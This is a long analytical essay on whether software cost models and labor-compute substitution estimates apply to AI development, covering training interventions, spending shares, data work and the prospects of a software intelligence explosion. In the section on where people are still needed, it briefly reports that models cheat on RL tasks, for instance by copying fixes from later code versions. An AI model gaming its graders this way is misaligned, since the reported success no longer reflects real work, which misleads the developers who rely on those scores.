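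The cost models differ on how much older tools saved. In COCOMO II, the effort multiplier for tools falls from 1.17 for a simple editor and debugger to 0.78 for a mature set of tools that covers the whole development process, which cuts effort by a third. The quality of the staff matters much more. A simplified version of the model has a single multiplier for the ability of analysts and programmers and how often they leave, and it ranges fourfold, from 2.12 to 0.50.

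Putnam was more optimistic about tools. In Putnam's model, each step up in technology multiplies the technology constant by about 1.6, and effort is inversely proportional to the cube of that constant. Putnam concluded that a project could cut its cost to about a quarter by buying a computer for the programmers' own use. That holds only if the schedule stays the same. If the project instead runs as fast as the staffing limit allows, both before and after the purchase, effort falls by about 45 percent and time by only 18 percent.

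QSM's newer data suggest that decades of better tools changed the work itself more than how groups carry it out. The multiplier of 2.0 is only a little lower than the 2.15 and 2.5 from the early research. QSM concluded that getting a group to work together on one project takes about as long as it did almost 40 years earlier. Tools that reduce effort still shorten projects, but because time varies with the cube root of effort, an eightfold reduction in effort only halves the time.

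COCOMO II's published constants date from 2000, and no rating on its tool scale describes an agent that writes the code itself. Its measure of size is also doubtful for AI-written code. For code from a generator program, the USC Center for Software Engineering tells users to count the instructions people give the generator, not the lines it produces. By that rule, a system of 500,000 lines written mostly by AI might count as a much smaller project, even though people may still have to understand and test every line.

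The model can be used to compare the effects of making people more productive and adding more people. Suppose an AI tool halved the effort for the original system, a larger saving than any tool rating in the manual allows. Effort would fall to about 1,370 person-months, and the nominal schedule would fall to 36 months with 37 people. If the company kept all 60 people on the project, it would take about 29 months, based on interpolation between the manual's multipliers. Without the tool, the project would take 34 months with 115 people.

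A company that runs thousands of AI agents in parallel does not get the same advantage, because the agents resemble extra staff. The time they save depends on how well they divide the work and keep track of what the others are doing.

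## Whether software cost research fits AI development

The evidence on team size and schedules comes from ordinary software projects. AI companies write software, but they also run experiments and prepare data, and formulas based on lines of code may describe that work poorly.

### Dividing up a machine learning system

The usual remedy for Brooks's law is to split a system into parts that small teams can build separately. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google explained why this is harder with machine learning. They wrote that a mature system might contain at most 5 percent machine learning code, with the rest being "glue code" that gets data into and out of the learning software. "Technical debt" is work that a team puts off to build something quickly and has to do later, often with more effort.

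Sculley and colleagues summed up the main difficulty as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one team changes one input to a model, retraining can change how much weight the model gives to all the others. Even fixing a model's errors can make the whole system worse if a second team has trained its own model to compensate for them, because the second model keeps compensating after the errors are gone. Sculley and colleagues also warned that results from small-scale prototypes rarely hold at full scale. They were describing their experience and did not measure how much effort these problems required.

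Four years later, for *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), Amershi, Begel and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft and got survey replies from 551 of the 4,195 they contacted. People at every level of experience named data as their biggest challenge. Concern about training and education was less common among more experienced people, but the most experienced group mentioned problems of scale about three times as often as the least experienced. They also found that teams had trouble keeping models separate, because the models affected one another during training and tuning.

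Both studies predate ChatGPT, and most of the people in them were adding AI to products such as search engines. More recent records from language model training support the warning about scale. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a Korean cluster of 63 servers with eight chips each. Training on 60 of the servers hit a storage bottleneck that had not appeared in tests on two to four. Five organizations had to pool their monitoring data to find the cause. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that optimizations from small tests often worked poorly on large clusters, so engineers kept rewriting the code during runs that lasted months.

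The evidence on entanglement is more mixed. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) used reinforcement learning to train five copies of a 375-billion-parameter model, each in a different area, such as search or scientific reasoning, and then combined their weights into a single model. The merge took a few minutes and kept most of what each copy had gained, though the team needed another 8.6 days of training to fix the remaining gaps. With this method, five groups can work on five skills independently, which Sculley and colleagues would have thought difficult.

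The K2 Team also found that four models of very different sizes learned at nearly the same relative pace, and Reflection AI used small models to predict correctly how well Beam would learn. Small tests can therefore be a good guide to how a model learns, even when they don't reliably show whether the training infrastructure will work.

### Who steps in when a training run breaks

Meta trained the language model OPT-175B on 992 chips. *OPT* (2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Each time, staff paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. Meta estimated that the system also restarted automatically more than 70 times. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports over 40 interruptions in one two-week period. The model's error also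 sometimes climbed suddenly during training, and staff then went back to an earlier copy and made the model learn in smaller steps.

Two years later, Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 47 were planned. Meta attributed about 78 percent of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and 54 to software bugs. But people had to intervene significantly only three times, and never because the training had diverged.

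| Run | Chips | Period | Interruptions | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 2 months | over 100 from hardware | at least 35 manual restarts |
| Llama 3 405B | up to 16,384 | 54 days | 466 | 3 significant interventions |
| Lablup's cluster | 480 | 73 days | 21 recoveries | 17 manual recoveries |
| Beam | 6,144 | 21.9 days | 103 | 2 people on call |

The OPT run used about 60,000 chip-days (one chip running for one day) and the Llama 3 run about 885,000. People intervened roughly 170 times as often per chip-day during the OPT run. This may exaggerate the change, because the OPT figure counts manual restarts, which may take much less work than the "significant" interventions counted for Llama 3. But even if the Llama 3 staff made ten minor interventions for every significant one, interventions per chip-day fell more than tenfold. In COCOMO II, effort grows faster than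 the size of the project, but here it grew much more slowly than the size of the run.

Engineers had to build the automation first. Meta wrote its own version of the software that passes data between chips, along with tools for finding slow machines. This kind of work can replace a lot of hardware. *HLAT* (2024), about a model trained on Amazon's chips, reports that an experimental run without automatic recovery was up 77.83 percent of the time, while a later run with recovery was up 98.81 percent. That is 27 percent more uptime from the same chips. But there isn't much left to gain. The Llama 3 run already spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training, so eliminating every interruption would have added at most 11 percent more useful training time.

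Not all clusters are this automated. On the cluster Lablup studied, people handled 17 of the 21 recoveries. Median downtime was 3.3 hours for these manual recoveries, one of which took 53 hours, and 1.9 hours for automatic ones. Some delays came from failures at night or on weekends. But the automatic system once retried 30 times in a row without success. Finding the cause of a failure also takes more human work than restarting. *L4* (2025) examined jobs using an average of 941 chips and found that 89.9 percent of failures required detailed manual analysis of the logs.

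Some runs need far more attention than others. The K2 Team rewound its largest model's pretraining 40 times after problems that a simple restart did not fix. At one point the monitoring software restarted the run more than 40 times from the same saved copy, and training got past the problem only after a rollback to an earlier copy. The team had set no limit on these restarts because repeated failures help engineers locate the problem. By contrast, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one sudden jump in the model's error over an entire run.

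Many interruptions to training are deliberate. Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents in ByteDance's language model training over three months. In 9,582 of these, or 17 percent, engineers had stopped a job themselves to change the code or the data. Wan and colleagues compare training a language model to a scientific experiment. Better recovery software cannot remove the work of making these changes, because the engineers are trying to improve the run.

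### Staff and compute in the accounts

Current staff numbers for AI companies are vague. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of full-time employees, though each had fewer than Google DeepMind. Epoch AI tries to count only permanent, full-time staff, which leaves out part-time data contractors. It also warns that the totals are hard to compare because OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff.

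Spending figures are more useful. Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of three companies. The MiniMax and Z.ai figures come from documents the companies published when they went public. The Anthropic figures come from press reports and do not separate staff costs from other costs.

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
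| Research and development compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Running models for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included above | 27% | 15% |

The top row includes spending on final training runs. By Denain and Wu's estimates, these runs accounted for about 10 percent of all expenses at MiniMax and 7 percent at Z.ai, although the periods do not match exactly. Both companies therefore spent more on staff than on the final runs whose compute forecasters usually count.

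Staff costs have probably fallen as a share of Anthropic's spending since then. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, about as much as its total expenses in 2025. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. Staff costs would have to grow just as fast to keep their share, but OpenAI's headcount had been growing only 1.6-fold a year.

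### What a spending share can show

Under certain conditions, spending shows how much each input matters. Suppose a company spends $3 on compute for every $1 on staff and has divided its budget well, so that an extra dollar would buy the same amount of progress either way. Increasing compute by 1 percent costs three times as much as increasing staff by 1 percent, so it must also bring three times as much progress. In general,

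gain from 1% more labor / gain from 1% more compute = spending on labor / spending on compute

If staff and research compute are the only two inputs, labor's weight is its share of their combined cost. That share is about 25 percent for MiniMax, about 28 percent for Z.ai, and at most 41 percent for Anthropic. All three are much lower than the two-thirds that Whitfill and colleagues gave labor, or the 0.6 in Greenblatt's formula. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai slightly overstate labor's weight, because their staff costs include people who do no research.

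The rule fails when a company cannot buy as much of an input as it wants. If 20 specialists who know how to keep a very large training run stable earn $5 million each, they cost $100 million, or 1 percent of a $10 billion budget, so the rule gives them a weight of 1 percent. But if the company would hire 20 more at that salary and cannot find them, an extra specialist is worth more than the salary, and the true weight could be many times larger. Without the 20 it already has, the company might not be able to train the model.

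Competition should narrow the gap between what specialists are paid and what they are worth, because rivals bid for the same people. That doesn't work if the specialists refuse to move, or if most of what they know applies only to one company's systems. High pay also doesn't immediately produce more specialists if people can learn the job only by working on very large training runs.

Companies also contract for compute long before they use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's IPO prospectus, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic later finds it has too few engineers, it can't easily shift that money into salaries. Its accounts would then show high spending on compute even though another engineer would help more than the extra chips.

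AI tools further blur the distinction between compute and labor costs. When an engineer has an AI agent write code, the cost appears under compute, though the agent is doing engineering work. The more of this work AI does, the less staff's share of costs reflects how much engineering a company needs.

The 25 to 28 percent figure is therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating the effect of hiring a few more ordinary engineers in 2025, but it is poor evidence about rare specialists. It also can't show what would happen if labor became 100 times more plentiful, because that depends on how well labor can replace compute.

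### Progress with very little new code

COCOMO II bases its estimates on the number of new lines of code, but some improvements to AI models need almost none. The K2 Team had to choose how much text its largest model should process before each adjustment, so it tested three small models with two settings for this amount and nine learning rates, for 54 combinations in all. It then cut the amount for the largest model from 67 million tokens to 34 million, which changed one number in the recipe. On data kept out of training, the lower setting had helped two of the small models and slightly hurt the third, so the tests did not give a clear answer.

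Bug fixes can be just as small. In a training project on the Korean cluster, engineers fixed a mismatch between number formats, and training sped up by 13.7 percent. The fix may have taken only a few lines, but finding it required someone who understood the whole system. In both cases, counting lines of code misses most of the effort.

Adding people can also help more when nobody knows which idea will succeed. Suppose one team tries a new idea every month and each idea has a 10 percent chance of working. The team needs ten months on average to find one that works. Five teams trying different ideas have little to coordinate and need about 2.4 months on average, so they are 4.1 times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of 0.88, compared with about 0.45 for the COCOMO II project.

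The calculation generously assumes that all five teams have equally good ideas and enough chips. If they share the chips that one team used before, each experiment may take five times as long, which would eliminate the advantage of having more teams. For this kind of work, a shortage of compute could limit a larger staff's output long before communication does.

### Six weeks or four years

AI companies release models far more often than software cost models would suggest. Epoch AI lists nine named models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and the end of March 2025, or about one every six weeks. In COCOMO II, the 500,000-line system from the earlier example takes 45 months. At the same settings, adding even 5,000 lines takes two people nine months.

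One reason for the mismatch is that projects overlap. If a company always has the same number of projects under way,

time between releases = length of a project / number of projects under way

With 12 overlapping projects of 18 months each, a company would release something every six or seven weeks. GPT-4.5 is an example of this overlap. Epoch AI thinks its final training run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, and OpenAI released the model the following February. OpenAI released several other models during those roughly nine months, which don't include preparation.

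Companies also reuse earlier work. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 and the related reasoning models on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using an additional 1 to 30 percent of the compute that the original models needed. The K2 Team trained its models with an extended version of the software it had used for an earlier generation. Most releases therefore add to a system that a company has been building for years, and the first version of such a system would be a better test of a cost model.

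The release dates show that a forecaster should not treat each new model as a separate software project and add up the months, but they neither confirm nor refute the schedules in COCOMO II. The published research is most relevant to systems shared across a company, such as the training software, the data pipelines and the programs that serve models to users. For these, a λ between 0.2 and 0.55 is plausible. That range is probably too low for independent experiments, as long as there are enough chips. It does not apply to running a training job, where good automation has left the number of staff only weakly dependent on the number of chips.

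Problems in the shared systems can still delay all the other work. When the Korean project began using a new generation of Nvidia chips, some standard training software did not yet support them. Later, competing requests for the same files made training take more than eight hours to start. Hiring more people to think of experiments would not have fixed either problem.

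## How much of AI progress comes from data work

Software cost models can help estimate the work of building a data pipeline, but not the work of deciding what data should go through it. Most forecasts have no separate input for that second kind of work. Forecasters count gains from better data as software progress, often under the name "algorithmic progress". Whether they should expect this progress to continue depends partly on how much of it comes from data.

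### From labeling photos to copying office software

Before language models, data work often meant labeling. Companies paid many people small amounts, often through crowdsourcing websites, to mark what a photo showed or whether a review was positive. The work had low status, though mistakes in the data could have serious consequences. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people in 2020 who built AI for uses such as cancer detection and suicide prevention. Of these, 23 worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the US and 14 in four African countries.

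Of the practitioners interviewed, 92 percent had experienced at least one "data cascade", the researchers' term for an early data problem that causes more and more damage later, and 45.3 percent reported two or more in a single project. For example, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in real use when the images had small specks of dust on them. Teams often noticed such problems late because they had no good early measures of data quality, and some had to abandon their projects.

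The 92 percent figure doesn't apply to AI development in general, because Sambasivan and colleagues recruited participants partly through personal contacts and chose fields where good data is scarce and errors can hurt people. But a frontier company can also discover that its data was bad only after paying for the training run.

Language models changed data work because they learn first from unlabeled web text and then from examples that experts write. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) describes AI companies paying doctors and people with PhDs to write questions, answers and the reasoning that connects them. More recently, companies have also been buying reinforcement learning environments.

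Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and startups that build training environments for AI models, for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026. One kind of environment is a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, the software that financial analysts use to look up market data. In one task, a model might have to find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies, and the grader checks the figures. A single copy of an office program can be used for hundreds of tasks.

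The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Reinforcement learning compares different attempts at the same task, so if all of them succeed or all of them fail, the model learns nothing. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the model succeeds about 70 percent of the time, a company may drop the task for harder ones. People therefore have to keep making new tasks as the model improves.

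### Better data or better algorithms?

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates of the rate of software progress, whose error ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes the training that follows pretraining, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. At tenfold a year, software would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain that gain.

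Better data is one possible explanation for AI progress. Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which has nearly the same design and training setup but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of AI-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge admits that this argument rests on experience in the field rather than detailed measurements. To test it properly, researchers would train a 2022 design and a 2025 design separately on data from each year, using the same compute for every run.

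Millidge also points out that companies choose training data to suit the benchmarks. A model trained on thousands of similar questions will score higher on a benchmark, even if it has improved much less at everything else. Forecasters usually measure software progress with those benchmarks, so some of the measured gain may not carry over to other work.

Some data progress also comes from compute that forecasters have overlooked. In distillation, a company trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities and took only 3 percent as much compute to train. But DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT, so the total compute was 103 percent of BERT's. Each further model trained on the same large model's outputs does save compute, but a developer without a large model can't get that saving through data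 work alone.

Epoch AI thinks better data accounts for much of AI progress but isn't sure the numbers support this. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and AI-written data and still found very fast progress.

### Gains that grow with compute

The other explanation is that a few inventions become more valuable as training runs get larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without certain improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate effects gives 21.7, so some of the gains overlapped.

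That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so they compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network, at a range of sizes. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer. For a harder target, it needed 29 times as much. They then extended the curves to the amount of compute that notable models used in 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency |
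|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| All the other changes included | 2.6-fold |
| All of these together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. The second change came from the "Chinchilla" scaling laws of 2022, which showed that large models needed more training text for their size than developers had thought. Forecasters count it as an algorithmic improvement, though it meant that companies should get more data.

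Software can seem to improve without any new inventions when an existing invention's advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same kind of Transformer every year with steadily more compute. Its efficiency grows by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a standard Transformer. A forecaster who extends the 63 percent trend and attributes it to researchers will overestimate what more researchers could achieve without larger training runs.

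These estimates leave a limited role for data before 2024. The 3,360-fold total is a factor of 6.5 short of the 22,000-fold gain the researchers were trying to explain. If better data accounted for the whole difference, it would make up 19 percent of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but based on other studies they estimated that it contributed a threefold gain or less, which would be at most about 11 percent. They left this figure out of their total because they considered it too uncertain.

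Neither percentage refutes Millidge. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary web text, which training on expert answers about tax law may barely improve. Their analysis also stops at 2023, before RL environments became important. Epoch AI notes that AI improved in the year before its analysis, although training compute grew little. Better data is an easier explanation for this than inventions whose value depends on scale.

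The extrapolation is also long. The largest Transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers had to extend the LSTM curves across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The two main inventions still accounted for most of the progress when the researchers changed the gap between the slopes by 25 percent either way, but the total is less certain. Epoch AI, using earlier results from the same project, extended the curves to 10²³ operations and got a total gain of more than 20,000-fold.

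*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only if there is enough training compute to use them. A burst of automated research would then achieve little until companies built more data centers. But the paper also says that researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected compute to keep growing, and that they might look for different ones if it stopped. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the evidence can plausibly support arguments for or against a software intelligence explosion. Epoch AI adds that the limit may apply less to data, since better RL environments could improve a model without a larger training run.

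### One training recipe, many datasets

To isolate the effect of data, *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) varied only the choice of training text, keeping the model design, training program and amount of compute fixed at each of five scales. The scales ranged from a model with 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens to one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion. The study drew on 240 trillion tokens of web text collected before 2023. The researchers ran 416 experiments and tested the models on up to 53 tasks.

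Some choices mattered much more than others. Extracting the text from web pages with better software raised the average score on 22 of the tasks by at least 2.5 points. Two methods of removing duplicates gave almost the same results. The largest model scored between 35 and 44 percent on MMLU, depending on the details of the quality filter, a program that decides which pages to keep. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent.

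The best text filter was a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, trained on carefully chosen examples of good and bad text. Human quality ratings helped little in finding text that improved models. People could contribute more by choosing examples and running experiments than by rating pages.

According to Gundlach and colleagues, Li and colleagues' final dataset gave about a tenfold gain in compute efficiency, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 64 percent on MMLU, compared with 66 percent for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. The comparison with Llama 3 8B was not controlled, because the two models differed in more than their data.

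Companies can do much of this work on small models. Ten datasets ranked in a similar order on the smallest model and on a 6.9-billion-parameter one, with a correlation of 0.84. The correlation with the 6.9-billion-parameter ranking rose to 0.98 when the datasets were ranked on a 2.8-billion-parameter model instead. Training the smallest model takes 26 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 7,300 hours for the largest run of the five. A small team with a modest number of chips can therefore test many ideas about data.

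But filtering leaves less text to train on. The final dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2 percent of the original collection and about a sixth of what Reflection AI used to pretrain Beam. A company that needs more tokens has to repeat the best text, accept worse text or write more. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues warn that gains from small, carefully filtered datasets may not carry over to frontier models.

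### What companies pay for data

Much of the spending on data goes to companies that find experts and organize their work. Mercor, one of the largest, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70 percent from a year earlier, according to *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting by The Information. About 91 percent of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind AI products. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

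Spending on compute is far higher. Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

| What the money is for | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor's revenue from all customers, at its June 2026 rate | $2 billion a year | Qiezi |
| RL environments, as discussed at Anthropic in 2025 | over $1 billion for the following year | Barber and Denain |
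| OpenAI's research and development compute | about $19 billion projected for 2026 | Barber and Denain |
| All of OpenAI's compute | $50 billion planned for 2026 | Epoch AI |

Mercor's revenue from all its customers is only 4 percent of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute. Anthropic discussed spending $1 billion on RL environments, which is about a quarter of the $4.1 billion it spent on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But Anthropic's compute spending has risen so much since then that $1 billion would now be a much smaller share of it.

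Estimates for the whole industry are less reliable. *Feeding the machine*, a feature from late 2025, reports rough guesses by investors and insiders that AI companies spent over $10 billion on data that year. Millidge put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two of the best-known suppliers, at around $1 billion each, and Mercor took in less than $614 million in 2025. The three suppliers' combined revenue is about a quarter of the $10 billion. Smaller suppliers and the AI companies' own data teams would have to account for the rest, so the $10 billion figure may well be too high.

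Data looks much more important in the cost of a single RL task. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly gave prices of $200 to $2,000, with rare cases around $20,000. Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, estimates that AI developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during training. If a task is flawed, the developer loses both its price and that compute. Suppose a company can buy tasks for $500 each, with 30 percent of them flawed, or for $1,500 each, with 5 percent flawed. Including compute, each usable task costs about $4,140 in the first case and $4,110 in the second. Paying three times as much for better tasks would save a little money, even before counting the harm from a model that has learned to cheat.

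Companies can't buy as many good tasks as they want, so data could be important even if it accounts for a small share of their spending. The same is true of specialist engineers.

### Where people are still needed

AI already does a lot of data work. Programs filter the web, and models write exercises that other models check, as they did for Beam. An RL environment can also supply written examples. Once a grader can recognize success, a company can train the next model on the current model's successful attempts, so people don't have to write the solutions.

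Mercor's costs show how much of the work now uses compute. Foody (2026) states in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. That comparison leaves out the contractors, whom Mercor pays for their knowledge and who are still by far its largest cost.

Making sure that a high score means the model did the job seems to be the hardest part to automate. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named cheating by models as a main concern. In programming tasks, for example, a model may look up later versions of the code and copy the fix. One founder of an environment company said closing such loopholes takes many rounds of revision. When the model never succeeds at a task, someone also has to confirm that the task is possible, for instance by having a second expert try it without seeing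 the answer.

AI can make quality control harder as well as easier. One researcher at an AI company complained that people were using AI to build copies of websites that were too buggy to use for training. Another worried that contractors were having chatbots do their work. If nobody notices, the company pays an expert's rate for text its own model could have produced.

Good task designers need not be AI researchers. Interviewees valued knowledge of the field, skill at writing prompts and a sense of how people use the product. One suggested that the best task designers are probably people who have created widely used benchmarks. Designing AI evaluations takes much the same skill, and METR found that models designed no useful ones.

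### Scarce labor, purchasable labor or disguised compute

Filtering web text and generating practice problems are limited mostly by compute. People still have to set up the process, but a company with more chips can filter more text, generate more problems and test more data mixtures. If all data work were like this, a forecaster could count the chips used to produce the data along with those used for training, and data work would add no separate delay.

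Writing expert examples and ordinary RL tasks is labor, but companies can buy it. Mercor claims more than five million experts in its network. At the June rate, its contractors earn about $1.3 billion a year. At an illustrative average of $100 an hour, that would pay for the equivalent of about 6,700 full-time workers, so most of the five million are clearly not working full time. A founder cited by Barber and Denain said that finding experts isn't very hard. According to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to sell to Chinese AI developers. For this kind of work, a forecast based on total investment should do about as well as one based on compute.

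Managing the experts and controlling quality are closer to scarce labor. The same founder called maintaining quality at larger scale the main bottleneck, and another said it was what kept their company from earning more. Both sell environments and have reason to stress how hard they are to make, but a researcher at an AI company that might buy them gave a similar account. If the number of good tasks grows more slowly than compute, companies will use more chips on each task with diminishing benefit. AI will then improve more slowly than a compute forecast predicts until it can design and check the tasks itself.

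Mercor's growth roughly indicates whether the supply of data is keeping up with compute spending. The company expected to reach an annual rate of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026, up from $2 billion in June, a pace that would about double the rate each year. Compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic is growing faster. But Mercor has competitors, AI companies are moving more of this work in-house, and Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security incident in March. Companies may also be choosing to spend less on people because AI can do more of the work.

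The evidence fits the view that most data work is compute or labor that companies can buy, while the small part that requires skilled design and checking is scarce. This scarcity matters most for skills that are hard to grade. It would matter even more if AI reached what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, where ordinary experts can no longer supply better examples. A forecast that assumes companies can get data with money and chips should be about right for programming tasks with reliable tests. It is more likely to be too early for research judgment or running a long project, where people first have to work out how to tell good work from bad.

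## Whether more research labor can stand in for compute

How well a company can make up for a shortage of skilled people with chips, or the reverse, depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. Suppose σ is close to 0, and a company's staff can design and interpret 100 experiments a month while its chips can run 120. Hiring a fifth more people would let it run 120 experiments a month. After that, adding engineers, or even a million AI agents, wouldn't help until the company got more chips.

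So if σ is low, automating people's work would bring only a short burst of progress, even if people are the scarce input today. The burst would last only if σ is near or above 1.

Published models make opposite assumptions about what drives software progress. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* assumes that only cognitive labor does, and works out under what conditions AI that improves its own software would set off runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips. The main model of time horizons by Whitfill and colleagues assumes that only research compute drives software progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

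### Two answers from one dataset

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for frontier AI companies. They used data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, though the periods listed add up to 25 company-years. Staff numbers came from the business database PitchBook. Wages came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements for some years, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. They priced compute at the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using.

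Their method assumes that companies spend their research budgets efficiently. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, an efficient company uses more compute per employee, and the size of the change reveals σ:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, p is the price of compute, ln is the natural logarithm, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, σ is 1 if the company uses ten times as much compute per employee and 2 if it uses 100 times as much. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes.

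They then tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models. If training runs grow tenfold and experiments have to grow with them, ten times the research compute buys only the same number of experiments. This adds training compute, T, to the equation:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln(T) + constant

The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from 0, or fixed proportions.

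A made-up example shows how the same facts can give both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, the largest training run grows 1,000-fold, and a company uses 1,000 times as much research compute per employee. If research compute is measured in operations, its price fell tenfold and its use per employee rose 1,000-fold, so σ is 3. If it is measured in experiments that each use a fixed fraction of the largest run's compute, the price per experiment rose 100-fold but the number per employee didn't change, so σ is 0.

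The answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, and the data can't show this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. In effect, training compute appears on both sides of the second equation, and the estimate of σ comes only from how staff numbers moved with prices.

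The one-third figure is also doubtful. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending, which implies that the rest was about nine times as large. The two figures may define training differently. A wrong ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways:

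| Version | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Using local wages to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The second column stays near or below 0, as one would expect if the same assumption drives every version. The first column is less stable than it looks, because changing the compute price calculation alone brought σ below 1.

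Whether σ is above or below 1 matters a great deal for a software intelligence explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, even unlimited AI labor can raise research effort only to a ceiling. An explosion then requires each algorithmic improvement to make the next so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could have set it off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is above 1, the growing AI workforce can drive the explosion.

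### How AI research differs from a factory

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI companies, Epoch AI took a value of 0.7 from a study of labor and machinery in American manufacturing. Davidson responded in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The table uses the earlier CES formula, with equal weights on labor and compute, to show how many times faster software would improve if labor grew while compute stayed fixed.

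| σ | 100 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 8 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

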